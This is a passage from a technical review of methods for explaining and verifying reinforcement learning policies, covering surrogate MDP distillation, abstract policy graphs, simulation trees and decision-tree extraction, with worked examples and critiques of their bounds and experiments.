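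The model that learns the abstraction is a variational autoencoder. An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which compresses each input into a short code, and a decoder, which is trained to rebuild the input from the code. In a variational autoencoder, the codes are random, and training raises a lower bound on the probability that the model assigns to the recorded data. Here each code is a string of bits, so nine bits give 512 abstract states. Some bits hold the labels, which the user defines in advance. The encoder copies the labels and learns the other bits.

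The model trains on the original policy's states, actions and rewards. It learns to reconstruct them from the codes and to predict each next code from the current one. The component that predicts the action from the code becomes the distilled policy. If actions are continuous, such as the thrust of an engine, the method also learns a small set of discrete actions to represent them.

Predictability alone doesn't make a surrogate useful, because an encoder that gives every situation the same code makes the next code perfectly predictable. In Kemeny and Snell's terms, a single group containing every state is always lumpable. On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the encoder ended up using only two codes when training sampled the recordings uniformly. Delgrange and colleagues countered this by adding a bonus for using many codes and by sampling transitions from rare codes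 more often.

The distilled policy can also reach states that the original policy never visits, a problem that Ross and Bagnell described. The paper offers two remedies. One is to train the original policy from random starting points, so that it behaves sensibly in more states. The other, which resembles DAgger, is to collect the data with a mixture of the two policies. The distilled policy's share starts at up to one half and shrinks to zero. The experiments used both remedies for two of the five tasks.

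### Two losses and a bound

Two numbers measure how well the small MDP matches the environment. The discretiser is written φ, and a bar over a symbol means that it belongs to the small MDP.

L_R = E |R(s,a) − R̄(φ(s),a)|

L_P = E TV(φP(·|s,a), P̄(·|φ(s),a))

The reward loss L_R is the average difference between the real reward and the model's. The transition loss L_P is the average total variation distance (TV) between two distributions over the next abstract state. The first comes from taking a step in the environment and discretising the result, and the second comes from the model. For the three-state cycle, the distance is 1/2 in a and b and zero in c. The system spends two thirds of its time in a or b, so L_P is 1/3.

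Both averages run over the states and actions that occur when the distilled policy acts in the real environment. Delgrange and colleagues call such losses local. A global loss would take the worst case over all states, which nobody can measure in a continuous environment.

Let Q be the value of an action in the environment and Q̄ its value in the small MDP, with the distilled policy in charge of both. Then

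E |Q(s,a) − Q̄(φ(s),a)| ≤ (L_R + γ K L_P) / (1 − γ)

The constant K limits how large or uneven the model's values can be. For the discounted probability of reaching a labelled state, such as a crash, the bound simplifies to γ L_P / (1 − γ). Dividing by 1 − γ adds up the errors of all future steps and plays the same role as k in kδ. The proof assumes that rewards lie between −1/2 and 1/2, that the discretiser never merges situations with different labels, and that the agent's visits settle into stable long-run frequencies. Tasks that restart after every episode meet the last condition.

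A second bound applies to two situations that share a code, and it is much weaker when either situation is rare. It multiplies the losses by 1/ξ(s₁) + 1/ξ(s₂), where ξ(s) is the share of time the agent spends in situation s. If either situation occurs once in 10,000 steps, the multiplier exceeds 10,000. The discretiser can therefore merge a harmless situation with a rare, dangerous one even when the average loss is small.

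Since the environment's rules are unknown, one has to estimate the losses from samples. The result is probably approximately correct (PAC), meaning that the estimate lies within a tolerance ε of its target with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is now the accepted chance of failure. Measuring L_P directly would require restarting the environment many times from exactly the same state. Delgrange and colleagues instead measure 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the abstract state that came next. On average this quantity is never smaller than L_P, so the bound still holds when it replaces L_P.

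The required number of steps is ln(4/δ) / (2ε²), or about 33,400 with the published settings of ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.005. To guarantee the bound on values to the same tolerance with γ = 0.99, the theorem requires at least 10,000 times as many steps, or about 334 million. The formula relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which in its usual form assumes independent samples. Consecutive steps of one run are not independent, so they provide weaker evidence than the same number of independent samples.

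The measurable quantity also includes the environment's randomness as error. If the environment moves to one of two abstract states with equal probability and the model reproduces these probabilities exactly, L_P is zero but the measurable quantity is 1/2.

### What the experiments found

The 2021 experiments used five standard control tasks with between 512 and 65,536 abstract states. Delgrange and colleagues trained five models for each task and averaged the distilled policy's total reward over 30 episodes. The distilled policies eventually matched the originals. The reward loss stayed low, and the measured transition loss was between 0.2 and 0.6 for most models. Part of this loss comes from the binning problem, because the model represents a small movement that leaves the code unchanged as a random chance of staying in the same abstract state.

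*Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) replaces the variational autoencoder, whose training objective contained only substitutes for the two losses, so progress in training didn't guarantee a better bound. The new objective includes the losses themselves. Training minimises a Wasserstein distance between the original policy's behaviour in the environment and the distilled policy's behaviour in the small MDP.

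The newer method also corrects how the model predicts codes, by predicting the bits in order, each one depending on those before it. The earlier model predicted each bit separately, and a small example in the 2023 paper shows the resulting error. A starting state leads to a goal with probability 1/2 and to each of two unsafe states with probability 1/4. The first bit marks the goal and the second marks danger, so each is 1 half the time. Predicting the bits independently gives the goal probability 3/16 instead of 1/2. It also gives probability 1/4 to codes that are both goal and unsafe, which no state has.

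Delgrange and colleagues report that the Wasserstein version distils policies up to ten times faster, and that the distilled policies match and sometimes exceed the original policy's reward. For each task, they selected the model with the best balance of reward and losses.

| Task | Abstract states | Reward loss | Transition loss | Value gap | Discounted failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
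| CartPole | 512 | 0.005 | 0.40 | 3.71 | 0.032 |
| MountainCar | 1,024 | 0.014 | 0.38 | 2.84 | 0 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.035 | 0.65 | 2.22 | 0.002 |
| LunarLander | 16,384 | 0.021 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.070 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.027 | 0.54 | 4.33 | 0.035 |

The transition losses are too large for the bound to be informative. With γ = 0.99, the bound on the error in a failure probability is 99 times the transition loss, which gives 13 for LunarLander and 64 for Acrobot, although a probability cannot be wrong by more than 1. Guaranteeing an error below 0.1 would require a transition loss of about 0.001, roughly 130 times smaller than the lowest in the table.

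The models may still be good, because the measured loss overstates the true loss and the bound assumes that errors never cancel. But the evidence for their quality is then empirical. The value gap is the difference between the distilled policy's average discounted reward in the real environment and the value calculated from the small MDP. If these values use the scaled rewards that the theory assumes, they can range from −50 to 50, and the largest gap is about 4 percent of that range. The gap is measured only at the starting state, so errors elsewhere could cancel out.

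### Checking the small model

The last column of the table comes from model checking, an algorithmic way of establishing whether a model has a given property. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) explains that a checker either shows that every possible run satisfies the requirement or produces a run that violates it. For models with probabilities, the checker can instead calculate how likely a violation is. It gives failure states the value 1 and repeatedly sets every other state's value to the discounted average of its successors' values until these converge.

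In these experiments, failure meant reaching an unsafe position or angle in CartPole and LunarLander, missing the goal in MountainCar and Acrobot, and failing to reach and stay in a safe region in Pendulum. The figures are discounted, so a failure at step 100 counts 0.37 times as much as one at the start. If every CartPole failure came at step 100, its figure of 0.032 would mean that almost 9 percent of episodes failed.

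Wongpiromsarn and colleagues caution that such guarantees apply to the model and not to the actual system. In the cleaning robot's three-state chain, for example, a robot in Middle is equally likely to exit to Low or to High, so the checker correctly computes the probability of reaching Low before High as exactly 1/2. For the real robot, that probability is 1 if it is cleaning and 0 if it is on the dock, so 1/2 is wrong in both cases.

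One can also verify the network directly, without a surrogate. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes checks of a single decision from checks of whole runs. A single-decision check might prove that a navigation network never chooses "forward" for any sensor reading close to one in which an obstacle lies ahead. This needs no model of the environment, although the calculation can grow exponentially with the size of the network. But a policy that passes at every step can still end in a collision, because small deviations accumulate. Checks of whole runs need some description of the environment, and only three of the methods in the survey's comparison table cover more than one step. A surrogate MDP makes such checks tractable but introduces modelling error, which the two losses are meant to limit.

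### Which policy the guarantee covers

The bounds hold for the distilled policy, so they apply to the system in use only if an engineer installs that policy in place of the network. If the distilled policy serves only to explain the network, how closely it matches the network remains an open question. The published comparisons judge the match by total reward, but two policies can earn the same total with different actions.

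The two uses, replacing a policy and explaining it, can conflict. Delgrange and colleagues observe that distillation removes some of the original policy's instability, because the distilled policy acts similarly in nearly bisimilar situations and the original sometimes does not. This improves a replacement but is an error in an explanation, since it hides the erratic behaviour that a reader might most want to find. Policies that react strongly to noise, such as those for simulated robots, were laborious to distil, and the 2021 paper suggests treating a failed distillation as a sign that the original policy is fragile.

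The grouping is also specific to one policy. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) gives an example in which a discretiser merges two states. The current policy nearly always takes a safe action in both, and their values are almost equal, so merging them looks harmless. A second action earns 2 in the common state and loses 2/p in the rare one, which is reached with probability p. If p is 0.1, a policy that always takes the second action averages 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 20 = −0.2. An agent that noticed only the gains would switch to that policy, and nothing in the merged model would indicate the risk.

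A second example concerns states the policy rarely visits. Errors there barely affect the losses, because the losses are averages over visited states. The model assigns a reward of 20 to a state whose real reward is negative, so a planner that uses the model steers the agent towards it. The remedy in *Deep SPI* is to limit each policy update, keeping every action's new probability within a fixed ratio of the old one. A person reading a surrogate can't apply that remedy, and can only treat its predictions of what would have happened under other actions as unsupported wherever the recordings contain few of those actions.

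The bounds hold whether or not a reader can interpret the abstract states. The model selected for LunarLander has 16,384 abstract states, each a string of 14 bits. A few bits are labels written by a person, such as "leg touches the ground", and the rest are learned in training. The decoder can produce a typical situation for each code, which helps with a single state but doesn't make thousands of them readable. The losses also don't use the original network's weights or activations, so even with a tight bound, the model reveals no more about the network's internal computation than any other surrogate built from behaviour.

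## A test with a known answer: abstract policy graphs

A surrogate's abstract states may rest on the wrong features even if people can read them. This is hard to check for a trained network because nobody has a list of the features it responds to. Topin and Veloso therefore tested their method on a family of puzzles for which a computer can work out which features matter in every state. Their surrogate, the abstract policy graph, is a Markov chain whose abstract states each have a single action.

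### A manufacturing puzzle

In PrereqWorld, an agent has to make one particular item. There are m items, and the agent can hold at most one of each. Some items require others as prerequisites, and making an item normally uses up its prerequisites. The parameter ρ is the probability that a prerequisite survives, so nothing is random when ρ is 0. A state consists of m yes/no features that record which items the agent has. The agent loses one point for every action except the one that completes the final item and ends the episode. If it tries to make an item without the prerequisites, it still loses a point, and the state doesn't change.

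Topin and Veloso illustrate the puzzle with four items and ρ = 0. The agent has to make item 1, which requires items 3 and 4. Item 3 requires item 4, and item 4 requires nothing. Item 2 is a distraction, since no other item requires it. An agent that starts with nothing has to make item 4, then item 3, then item 4 again because making item 3 used up the first one, and finally item 1.

These rules determine the best policy and each state's value, or expected future reward, under it.

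| Items held, apart from item 2 | Best action | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | Make 4 | −3 |
| 4 | Make 3 | −2 |
| 3 | Make 4 | −1 |
| 3 and 4 | Make 1 | 0 |

Each row covers two states, one with item 2 and one without. A good surrogate of this policy should have four abstract states and ignore item 2.

### Sorting, splitting and counting

The method needs a deterministic policy, its value function and a set of recorded transitions. The value function is usually available because many deep reinforcement learning algorithms learn one along with the policy. The features must be yes/no questions. For a sensor reading, someone has to supply questions such as "is the battery under 30 percent?", although the network still receives the reading itself.

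1. Sort the transitions that match the finished policy by action.
2. In each group, calculate the importance of every feature, which measures how strongly the value varies with that feature.
3. Find the group that contains the most important feature, and split it into the states where the feature is 0 and those where it is 1.
4. Recalculate the importances in the two new groups, and repeat until no feature in any group has an importance above a threshold ε.
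5. Count the transitions between the final groups.

Ideally, Topin and Veloso would group states from which the agent takes similar actions at every future step. That comparison often takes too much computation, so they compare the states' values instead, reasoning that states with similar values lead to similar future rewards.

Once the algorithm has split a group on a feature, that feature has the same value throughout each resulting group, so its importance there drops to zero. Each recorded transition can therefore go through at most one split per feature, and each split requires a new calculation for every feature. In the worst case, the running time grows quadratically with the number of features and linearly with the number of transitions.

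For a yes/no feature, the importance is

I = (q₀ − q₁) √(p₀p₁)

Here p₀ is the share of the group's states in which the feature is 0, and q₀ is the average value of those states. p₁ and q₁ are the same quantities for states in which the feature is 1. The sign shows the direction of the difference, but the algorithm compares only absolute values. The formula comes from *The Feature Importance Ranking Measure* (Zien, Krämer and colleagues, 2009) and was designed for any model that outputs a number. The general definition, which also covers features with many possible values, takes the model's average output at each value of the feature and calculates the standard deviation of those averages.

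In the four-item puzzle, sorting the states by action produces three groups, because the agent never makes item 2. The "make 4" group contains four states, two with a value of −3 and two with a value of −1. If each state occurs once in the recordings, item 3 has p₀ = p₁ = 1/2, q₀ = −3 and q₁ = −1. Its importance is (−3 + 1) × 1/2 = −1, which has an absolute value of 1. Item 2 has an importance of zero, because the average value is −2 with or without it. Items 1 and 4 are absent from all four states, so their importance is also zero.

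With a threshold of 0.5, the algorithm splits the group on item 3 and then stops, since all the states in each group now have the same value. This gives the four rows of the table, joined in a line by transitions with probability 1.

### What the threshold allows

Topin and Veloso set ε to the smallest difference in value between the best and second-best actions, which is 1 in PrereqWorld. They interpret a feature's importance as the expected change in value when the feature switches from 0 to 1. On this reading, once splitting stops, the expected change from any switch should be at most ε.

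The paper's own four-item puzzle contradicts this. Item 3 has an importance of exactly 1, which does not exceed the threshold, so the algorithm does not split the "make 4" group even though item 3 changes the value by 2. The merged abstract state then leads to "make 3" half the time and "make 1" the other half, but an agent that starts with nothing always makes item 3 next.

The misreading comes from the factor √(p₀p₁), which is at most one half. Zien and colleagues show that for a yes/no feature the formula gives the change in the average output over one standard deviation of the feature. A full switch from 0 to 1 covers at least two standard deviations. A feature present in half the states can therefore shift the average value by 2ε without causing a split. The shift can reach 3.3ε for a feature present in one state in ten and about 10ε for one present in one state in a hundred, so rare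 but serious conditions, such as an alarm, are most likely to go unnoticed.

The grouping also depends on how often the agent visits each state. Suppose the recordings contain one complete run from each of the eight starting states of the four-item puzzle. In these runs, the agent makes item 4 three times as often when it holds item 3 as when it doesn't, and the importance of item 3 falls from 1 to 0.87.

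It isn't clear how often such mergers happened in the experiments. In Topin and Veloso's published graph for an eight-item puzzle, every transition has probability 1, and they report that predictions are consistently correct when nothing is random. The mergers may have been rare in their larger puzzles, or their program may have differed from the printed description.

A lower threshold would not solve every problem, because averages can hide a feature's effect. Suppose a machine has two switches, and a state is worth 10 if exactly one switch is on and 0 otherwise. The average value is 5 whether a given switch is on or off, so both switches have an importance of zero. The algorithm would leave all four combinations in one group at any threshold.

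### Which features the graph reports

To explain a single decision, Topin and Veloso list the features the algorithm split on to create the current abstract state. They take the agent to ignore all other features as long as the listed ones stay the same. This does not follow from the algorithm, because it has already separated some states by action before it starts splitting.

In the four-item puzzle, an agent with no items makes item 4. With a threshold of 0.5, the only feature listed for this state is item 3. But if the agent is given item 4, it makes item 3 instead, so item 4 also determines the action. It is missing from the list because no state in the "make 4" group contains it. The "make 1" group needs no splits, although both prerequisites are essential.

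For the eight-item puzzle, Topin and Veloso correctly describe the abstract state for the final step as the group of states that contain both prerequisites. That description could not have come from the splits, so Topin and Veloso presumably also looked at what the states in the group have in common. On its own, the list explains why one "make 4" state is worth more than another, but not why the agent makes item 4.

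The importance measure also reflects association, so a feature's importance can differ from how much the model uses it. Zien and colleagues present it as an advantage that their measure can give importance to a feature the model does not use, if it is correlated with features the model does use. The measure can also miss a feature that the model uses. A suppressor is unrelated to the outcome but helps a model remove noise from another feature, and *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) proves, for a simple model of such data, that the measure gives the suppressor an importance of zero.

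For example, suppose the cleaning robot's battery gauge reads too high in warm rooms, and its network uses a thermometer to correct the reading. If the true charge is unrelated to the room temperature, the average value is the same in warm and cool rooms, so the thermometer has no importance by this measure, even though the robot would misjudge its battery without it.

### Results on PrereqWorld

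For each plotted point, Topin and Veloso generated 100 random puzzles. They evaluated each puzzle 1,000 times, except when measuring the size of the graphs. They chose the prerequisites so that the expected number of actions to finish was within 10 percent of 2m.

One experiment tested whether a graph built from some of the states identifies the important features in states generally. With 15 items there are 32,768 states, and in half of them the agent already has the final item. Graphs built from 10 percent of the remaining 16,384 states correctly classified over 93 percent of features as important or unimportant. Graphs built from 80 percent classified 98.7 percent correctly, both with and without randomness. Topin and Veloso attribute the errors to the order of the splits, since the algorithm always splits on the feature that looks best at that step.

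The scores are high, but each explanation covers 15 features. At 93 percent, an explanation contains about one mistake on average. At 98.7 percent, about one explanation in five contains a mistake if the mistakes are spread out. There is also no baseline for comparison. If only 3 of the 15 features matter in a typical state, calling every feature unimportant would be correct 80 percent of the time.

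Topin and Veloso do not explain how they computed the correct answers. With so few states, a program could test the graphs independently by changing each feature in turn and checking whether the policy's output changes. If they instead ran their own algorithm on all the states, the experiment measured how well a graph generalises from a sample, and any error in the algorithm would be counted as correct.

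Another experiment used the graphs to predict the agent's actions several steps ahead, with half the states recorded. When prerequisites sometimes survived, accuracy declined steadily as the graphs predicted further ahead, but it never collapsed. This decline is expected when states in the same group have different probabilities of leaving it. Predicting the current action is a weaker test, because grouping states by action makes the graph match the policy in every recorded state.

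The last experiment increased the number of items from 5 to 30, which raised the number of states from 32 to 1,073,741,824. The number of abstract states grew more slowly than the number of items. Topin and Veloso suggest that the size of a graph depends mainly on how many actions the task requires. The puzzles were well suited to showing this because, by design, the number of actions stayed close to 2m while the number of states doubled with each added item. The recordings still grew with the number of states, because the number of transitions was always half the number of unfinished states, or about 268 million for the largest puzzles.

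### From exact policies to trained networks

Topin and Veloso computed all of these policies by value iteration, not with a neural network. Value iteration keeps a table with the value of every state and updates it until the values stop changing, so the results are essentially exact. A network only estimates these values, and an estimation error can cause a meaningless split or prevent one that matters. The features were also ideal, because each was already a yes/no fact with an obvious meaning, and together they described the state completely.

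Liu, McCalmon and colleagues (2023) ran the algorithm on trained networks while evaluating their own method, CAPS, in *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions*. CAPS clusters states and labels the clusters in plain English. The agents learned five standard tasks through proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common training algorithm whose policies give each action a probability. Liu and colleagues simulated about 2,000 steps per task and measured how often each graph's action matched the agent's. They averaged the results over ten graphs per method.

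CAPS matched or beat Topin and Veloso's graphs on every task except Cliffworld. Liu and colleagues say the Cliffworld policy was so close to deterministic that the older method could succeed by memorising state-action pairs. The conference version, *CAPS* (McCalmone, Le and colleagues, 2022), names Gridworld as the exception, although Gridworld isn't among the five tasks it lists. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Topin and Veloso designed their method for deterministic policies. It also measures only agreement on actions, since nobody knows which features the trained networks use.

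### Equal values, different behaviour

McCalmone and colleagues also caution that similar states do not always share an action or a value. A more serious problem for abstract policy graphs is the reverse, that states with the same value can call for different behaviour. *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2019) gives an example of two states with equal optimal values but different best actions. Topin and Veloso avoid this for the current action by sorting states by that action, but later actions can still differ.

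Two states may also have equal values because a difference in immediate reward cancels a difference in future reward, as *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. Suppose the cleaning robot can earn a total of 10 points from either of two rooms, immediately in one and later in the other. If it cleans in both rooms and there is no discounting, the algorithm has no basis for separating them. PrereqWorld largely avoids such cases because every action before the last carries the same penalty, so the value is a count of the expected actions remaining. In tasks with several kinds of rewards and penalties, value is a poorer guide to what the agent will do.

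One remedy is to group states by more than their value. *TripleTree* (Bewley and Lawry, 2020) grows a decision tree whose splits make each group more uniform in the agent's action, the value, and the change in the state from one step to the next. The user sets the weight of each. The method finds thresholds on numerical features automatically, so nobody has to turn the features into yes/no questions first. It then counts moves between groups and records how long the agent stayed in each.

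Bewley and Lawry tested this on a simulated vehicle on a straight road, with two features, two actions and 10,000 recorded steps. Trees with equal weights eventually predicted the action and the change in state almost as well as trees devoted to either one, but they predicted value noticeably worse than trees devoted to value. These target policies also came from exact computation, so the experiment doesn't show how a network's errors would affect the method.

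### Simulating the future from the current state

*SPOTting the Future* (Gozlan and Goldman, 2026) also avoids bad groups, by not grouping states at all. Whenever someone needs an explanation, its method, SPOT (Sampling Policy Observation Tree), simulates what could happen next. It starts from the agent's current state, draws N actions from the policy, and creates a branch for each distinct action, labeled with the number of times that action came up. A simulator supplies the state that follows each action, and SPOT repeats the procedure from there until the tree reaches a chosen depth.

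SPOT has no grouping error because it keeps every simulated state separate, but it needs a simulator that can start from the current situation, and it covers only the near future. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* also limits its scope, explaining the policy only within a fixed distance of the current state so that it can handle states with more features. An abstract policy graph needs no simulator and covers the whole policy.

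Gozlan and Goldman prove that as N grows, the most frequently sampled action becomes almost certain to be the policy's most probable action. This adds little, because SPOT already requires access to the policy's probabilities. The theorem also does not cover the simulated futures. The algorithm simulates each action once per state, so in a random environment a branch shows one possible outcome without its probability.

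The case study is a traffic light at a simulated four-way junction. A PPO agent chooses among four signal phases every five seconds and earns reward for reducing waiting times. SPOT samples 100 actions at each state and looks ahead three decisions, or fifteen seconds. It then compares the most likely path with the path that starts from the second most frequently sampled action, using quantities such as rewards, queue lengths and the agent's confidence. Based on this comparison, it advises a human operator to TRUST, WATCH or INTERVENE.

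Gozlan and Goldman then blocked a lane for ten minutes beyond the range of the traffic sensors, so the agent's input continued to show light traffic there. Ten seconds into the blockage, SPOT recommended that the operator intervene and switch to another phase. About four minutes later, with the lane still blocked, it recommended trusting the agent. Gozlan and Goldman compare this with SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to a single decision and therefore gives no information about what happens afterwards. They conclude that SPOT detects the later effects of a disruption that the sensors miss.

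Two decisions from one scenario are weak evidence for that conclusion. Gozlan and Goldman do not report what SPOT would have advised at the same moments without the blockage, so the advice to intervene may have had another cause. The tree also shares the agent's blind spot, because every simulated state reaches the network through the same sensors. Any sign of the blockage would have to come from the simulated traffic, and the simulator already contained the stopped vehicle. At a real junction, a simulation started from the sensor readings would omit that vehicle.

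Gozlan and Goldman propose summarizing the whole policy by collecting trees from states where the choice of action makes a large difference. They have not yet implemented this, and they plan to test whether the explanations improve users' decisions.

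## Benchmark experiments: decision trees and finite-state machines extracted from networks

Topin and Veloso tested their graphs on a puzzle whose solution a computer can work out. Standard benchmarks, such as Atari games and simulated robots, have no such solution to check against, so the usual test is to let the surrogate act in place of the network and compare their scores. Most of these surrogates are decision trees for networks without memory, or finite-state machines for networks with memory.

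### Weighting states by the cost of a mistake

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which turns a network into a decision tree. It uses trees because a computer can prove properties of a tree much more easily than those of a network. VIPER follows DAgger's cycle of acting, labelling and refitting, but it also uses estimates of how much reward a wrong action would lose, whereas DAgger counts every wrong action as equally bad.

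1. Run the network, and record each state and the action taken.
2. Give each recorded state a weight that reflects the cost of a mistake there.
3. Draw a training set from the recordings, choosing states with probability proportional to their weights.
4. Fit a tree with CART, a standard algorithm that adds one yes/no test at a time and picks the test that best separates the actions.
5. Let the tree act, label the states it reaches with the network's actions, add them to the recordings, and return to step 2.
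6. After a set number of rounds, keep the tree that performs best in validation.

The weight is

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s,a)

Here Q(s,a) is the value of action a in state s when the network makes all later choices, and V(s) is the value when the network makes this choice too. Suppose the cleaning robot, with a full battery, can expect 50 points if it cleans and 49 if it goes to the dock first, so the weight is 1. With 5 percent charge, it can expect 40 points if it docks and none if it keeps cleaning and the battery dies, so the weight is 40. The low-battery state is therefore 40 times as likely to enter the training set, and even a small tree will probably choose the right action there.

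The weight is based on the worst action, even if the tree would choose a different one. A state with one disastrous action and two equally good ones therefore gets a high weight, although confusing the two good ones would do no harm.

Bastani and colleagues use a corridor to show why action agreement can be a poor guide to reward. The agent starts in the middle, and the best policy is to walk left and turn through a door just before the end, where it collects a large reward. A slightly smaller reward lies at the right-hand end. A surrogate that always walks left disagrees with this policy only at the door, but it receives no reward. One that always walks right receives nearly the full reward, even though it disagrees with the policy almost everywhere. VIPER's loss is lower for the second surrogate, which is the right choice if the surrogate will replace the policy. But the first surrogate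 is a much better explanation, because it describes what the policy does almost everywhere.

The weighting also tightens DAgger's error bound when the surrogate is accurate in the states where mistakes lose a lot of reward. The proof assumes a convex loss, which decision trees don't have, so for trees the method is a heuristic.

The main experiment used the Atari game Pong, in which two players return a ball with paddles and the first to 21 points wins. The original agent was a deep Q-network that took images as input and won every test game 21–0. The decision tree instead received the position and velocity of the ball and the position and motion of the paddle. Bastani and colleagues compared the smallest trees that reached a given margin of victory.

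| Margin in Pong | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

They attribute the smaller trees to greater accuracy in critical states. On CartPole, a three-node tree (one test and two actions) earned the maximum reward. Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, required a tree with 9,757 nodes, which earned 4,014 points compared with the network's 4,189.

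In a simplified Pong against a wall, a tree with 31 nodes played perfectly in 50 test runs, but an automated theorem prover then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle oscillates and can miss the ball. The original network did not fail from that position, so the test runs had missed a difference between the surrogate and the policy. Bastani and colleagues repaired the tree by adding one test to it, and the prover confirmed that the new version never loses. Making the paddle slightly longer also solved the problem.

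### A later test of the weighting

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) reports little benefit from the weighting. Its method, INTERPRETER, extracts a tree with either DAgger or VIPER's weighted version of it, then converts the tree into a short Python program. On small control tasks, the two versions reduced VIPER's weighted loss about equally well. On Pong, trees of the same size scored about the same on average, which contradicts the results in the table above.

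Kohler and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. The estimates of future reward may have been poor, their trees use a richer kind of test, and their method limits the number of leaves, whereas VIPER limits the depth. They did not test these explanations separately.

The first reason is plausible for networks trained by PPO. These networks do not learn Q, so both papers substitute the logarithm of the probability that the network gives each action. The weight is then large wherever some action is very improbable, but ordinary PPO training doesn't guarantee that an improbable action is much worse than the others. Kohler and colleagues also print a slightly different formula, with an average of Q over the actions in place of V(s). The comparison is therefore good evidence that the benefit depends on the set-up, but it does not show that weighting is useless when Q is accurate.

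On Atari games, Kohler and colleagues found that trees that can test the difference between two features, called oblique trees, were essential for matching the networks' scores. An ordinary tree tests one feature at a time, such as the height of the ball. In Pong, the right move depends on whether the ball is above or below the paddle, which is a difference between two heights. An ordinary tree can only approximate this condition with a staircase of single-feature tests. INTERPRETER adds the difference between every pair of features to the inputs, so the tree can express the condition in one test.

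With 64 nodes, the programs matched or beat the networks on six of eight Atari games. The versions used randomly repeat some actions, so a memorised sequence of moves would not be enough. The programs also matched the networks on half-cheetah and a simulated swimmer but failed on Walker2d and Hopper, which simulate walking and hopping robots. In the standard versions of those two tasks, a fall ends the episode, which may be why small errors were so damaging.

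In Tennis, a single program with 64 nodes also failed to match the network. Two programs with 32 nodes each, one for each side of the net, did better than a single program with 32 or 64 nodes. Dividing the task at the right place mattered more here than the total number of tests.

An engineer can also improve the programs by editing them, though this doesn't change the original network. In Seaquest, the original agent picked up divers but rarely brought them to the surface. Kohler and colleagues added one line that sends the submarine up when a diver is on board, and the share of cases with at least one rescue rose from 18.6 to 98.5 percent. In Pong, one of the program's six tests used the opponent's height, which is almost perfectly correlated with the ball's. Replacing it with the ball's height left the normal score unchanged and kept performance from dropping in a version where the opponent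 stops moving after each return.

Kohler and colleagues also applied INTERPRETER to a policy with a known rule. In a simulation of maize farming, a human expert's policy applies 27, 35 and 54 units of fertiliser on days 39, 45 and 80 after sowing. The extracted program chose the same action every time, but its tests compare quantities such as nitrogen minus grain weight and nitrogen minus biomass with fixed thresholds. Kohler and colleagues report that the feature importances agree with agronomic principles and that an agricultural expert validated them. But the expert's rule, as they describe it, depends only on the number of days since sowing, so the program would mislead a reader about what determined the expert's actions.

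### Turning pixels into symbols

A decision tree is readable only if its inputs are readable, and many Atari agents take raw images as input. Sieusahai and Guzdial (2021) extract objects from the images automatically in *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain*. Their program treats the most common colour as the background and groups neighbouring pixels of any other single colour into a sprite. Each sprite has a shape and a position, and its velocity is the change in position since the previous frame. They used ordinary decision trees as surrogates for Rainbow networks, an improved kind of deep Q-network.

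They recorded 25 episodes starting with 0 to 24 idle steps, and tested the trees on five more starting with 25 to 29 idle steps. On the 11 games with simple graphics, the trees chose the same action as the agent in 90 to 99.9 percent of the test steps. They matched the agent in only 68 percent of steps on Demon Attack and 58 percent on Boxing, where moving figures break into changing groups of pixels.

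The high figures may partly reflect repetition, since the test games differed from the training games only in the length of the initial wait and long stretches may have been nearly identical. When the game randomly repeated the previous action a quarter of the time, agreement on new games was lower for most titles, falling from 99.5 to 65.3 percent in Space Invaders. Sieusahai and Guzdial give no simple baseline, such as the share of steps in which the agent takes its most common action.

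They tested whether the trees used the right features by changing the image. They identified the sprites that contributed most to the tree's prediction, replaced their values with values from other states, and checked whether the network's action changed. The action changed in 72 percent of cases on average, from 41 percent in Asterix to 95 percent in Ms. Pac-Man. This suggests that the network responds to those sprites, but they did not compare this with the effect of changing randomly chosen sprites. That comparison matters because an altered image can be unlike anything in training, and a network might change its action in response to almost any such alteration.

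Sieusahai and Guzdial prove that converting pixels to sprites loses no information, because the sprites together contain every pixel. The conversion can still make information hard for a tree to use. In Breakout, the ball and paddle have the same colour, so they become a single new sprite when they touch. The features also give each object's absolute position, but a boxer's best move depends on the opponent's relative position. Sieusahai and Guzdial partly attribute the poor result on Boxing to this. INTERPRETER addresses the same problem by using differences between features.

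INTERPRETER uses a tool called OCAtari to read the coordinates of objects from the game's memory, so it doesn't need image recognition. The resulting features are clean and named, but they cover only the objects on OCAtari's list. A tree can't use the oxygen level in Seaquest if the list omits it, and it has no map of the maze in Ms. Pac-Man if the walls are classed as background. Kohler and colleagues also remove features that never change, which leaves 54 of the 172 in Seaquest.

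A network can learn the features instead. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, do this in Ms. Pac-Man, where the agent has nine actions, and Road Runner, where it has 18. An image-processing network reduces each input to 16 numerical features. For each state, the method calculates Shapley values, which divide the agent's output into contributions from the 16 features. It then groups these lists of contributions into as many clusters as there are actions.

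For every pair of clusters, the method picks the recorded state nearest to halfway between their centres. These boundary states are meant to show where the agent is about to switch from one action to another. The original SILVER method handled tasks with two actions and inferred the action at a boundary from the clusters. With more actions, a state may lie near several clusters, so Qian and Zhao label each boundary state with the action the trained policy chooses there. They then fit a decision tree, a linear regression and a logistic regression to the labelled states.

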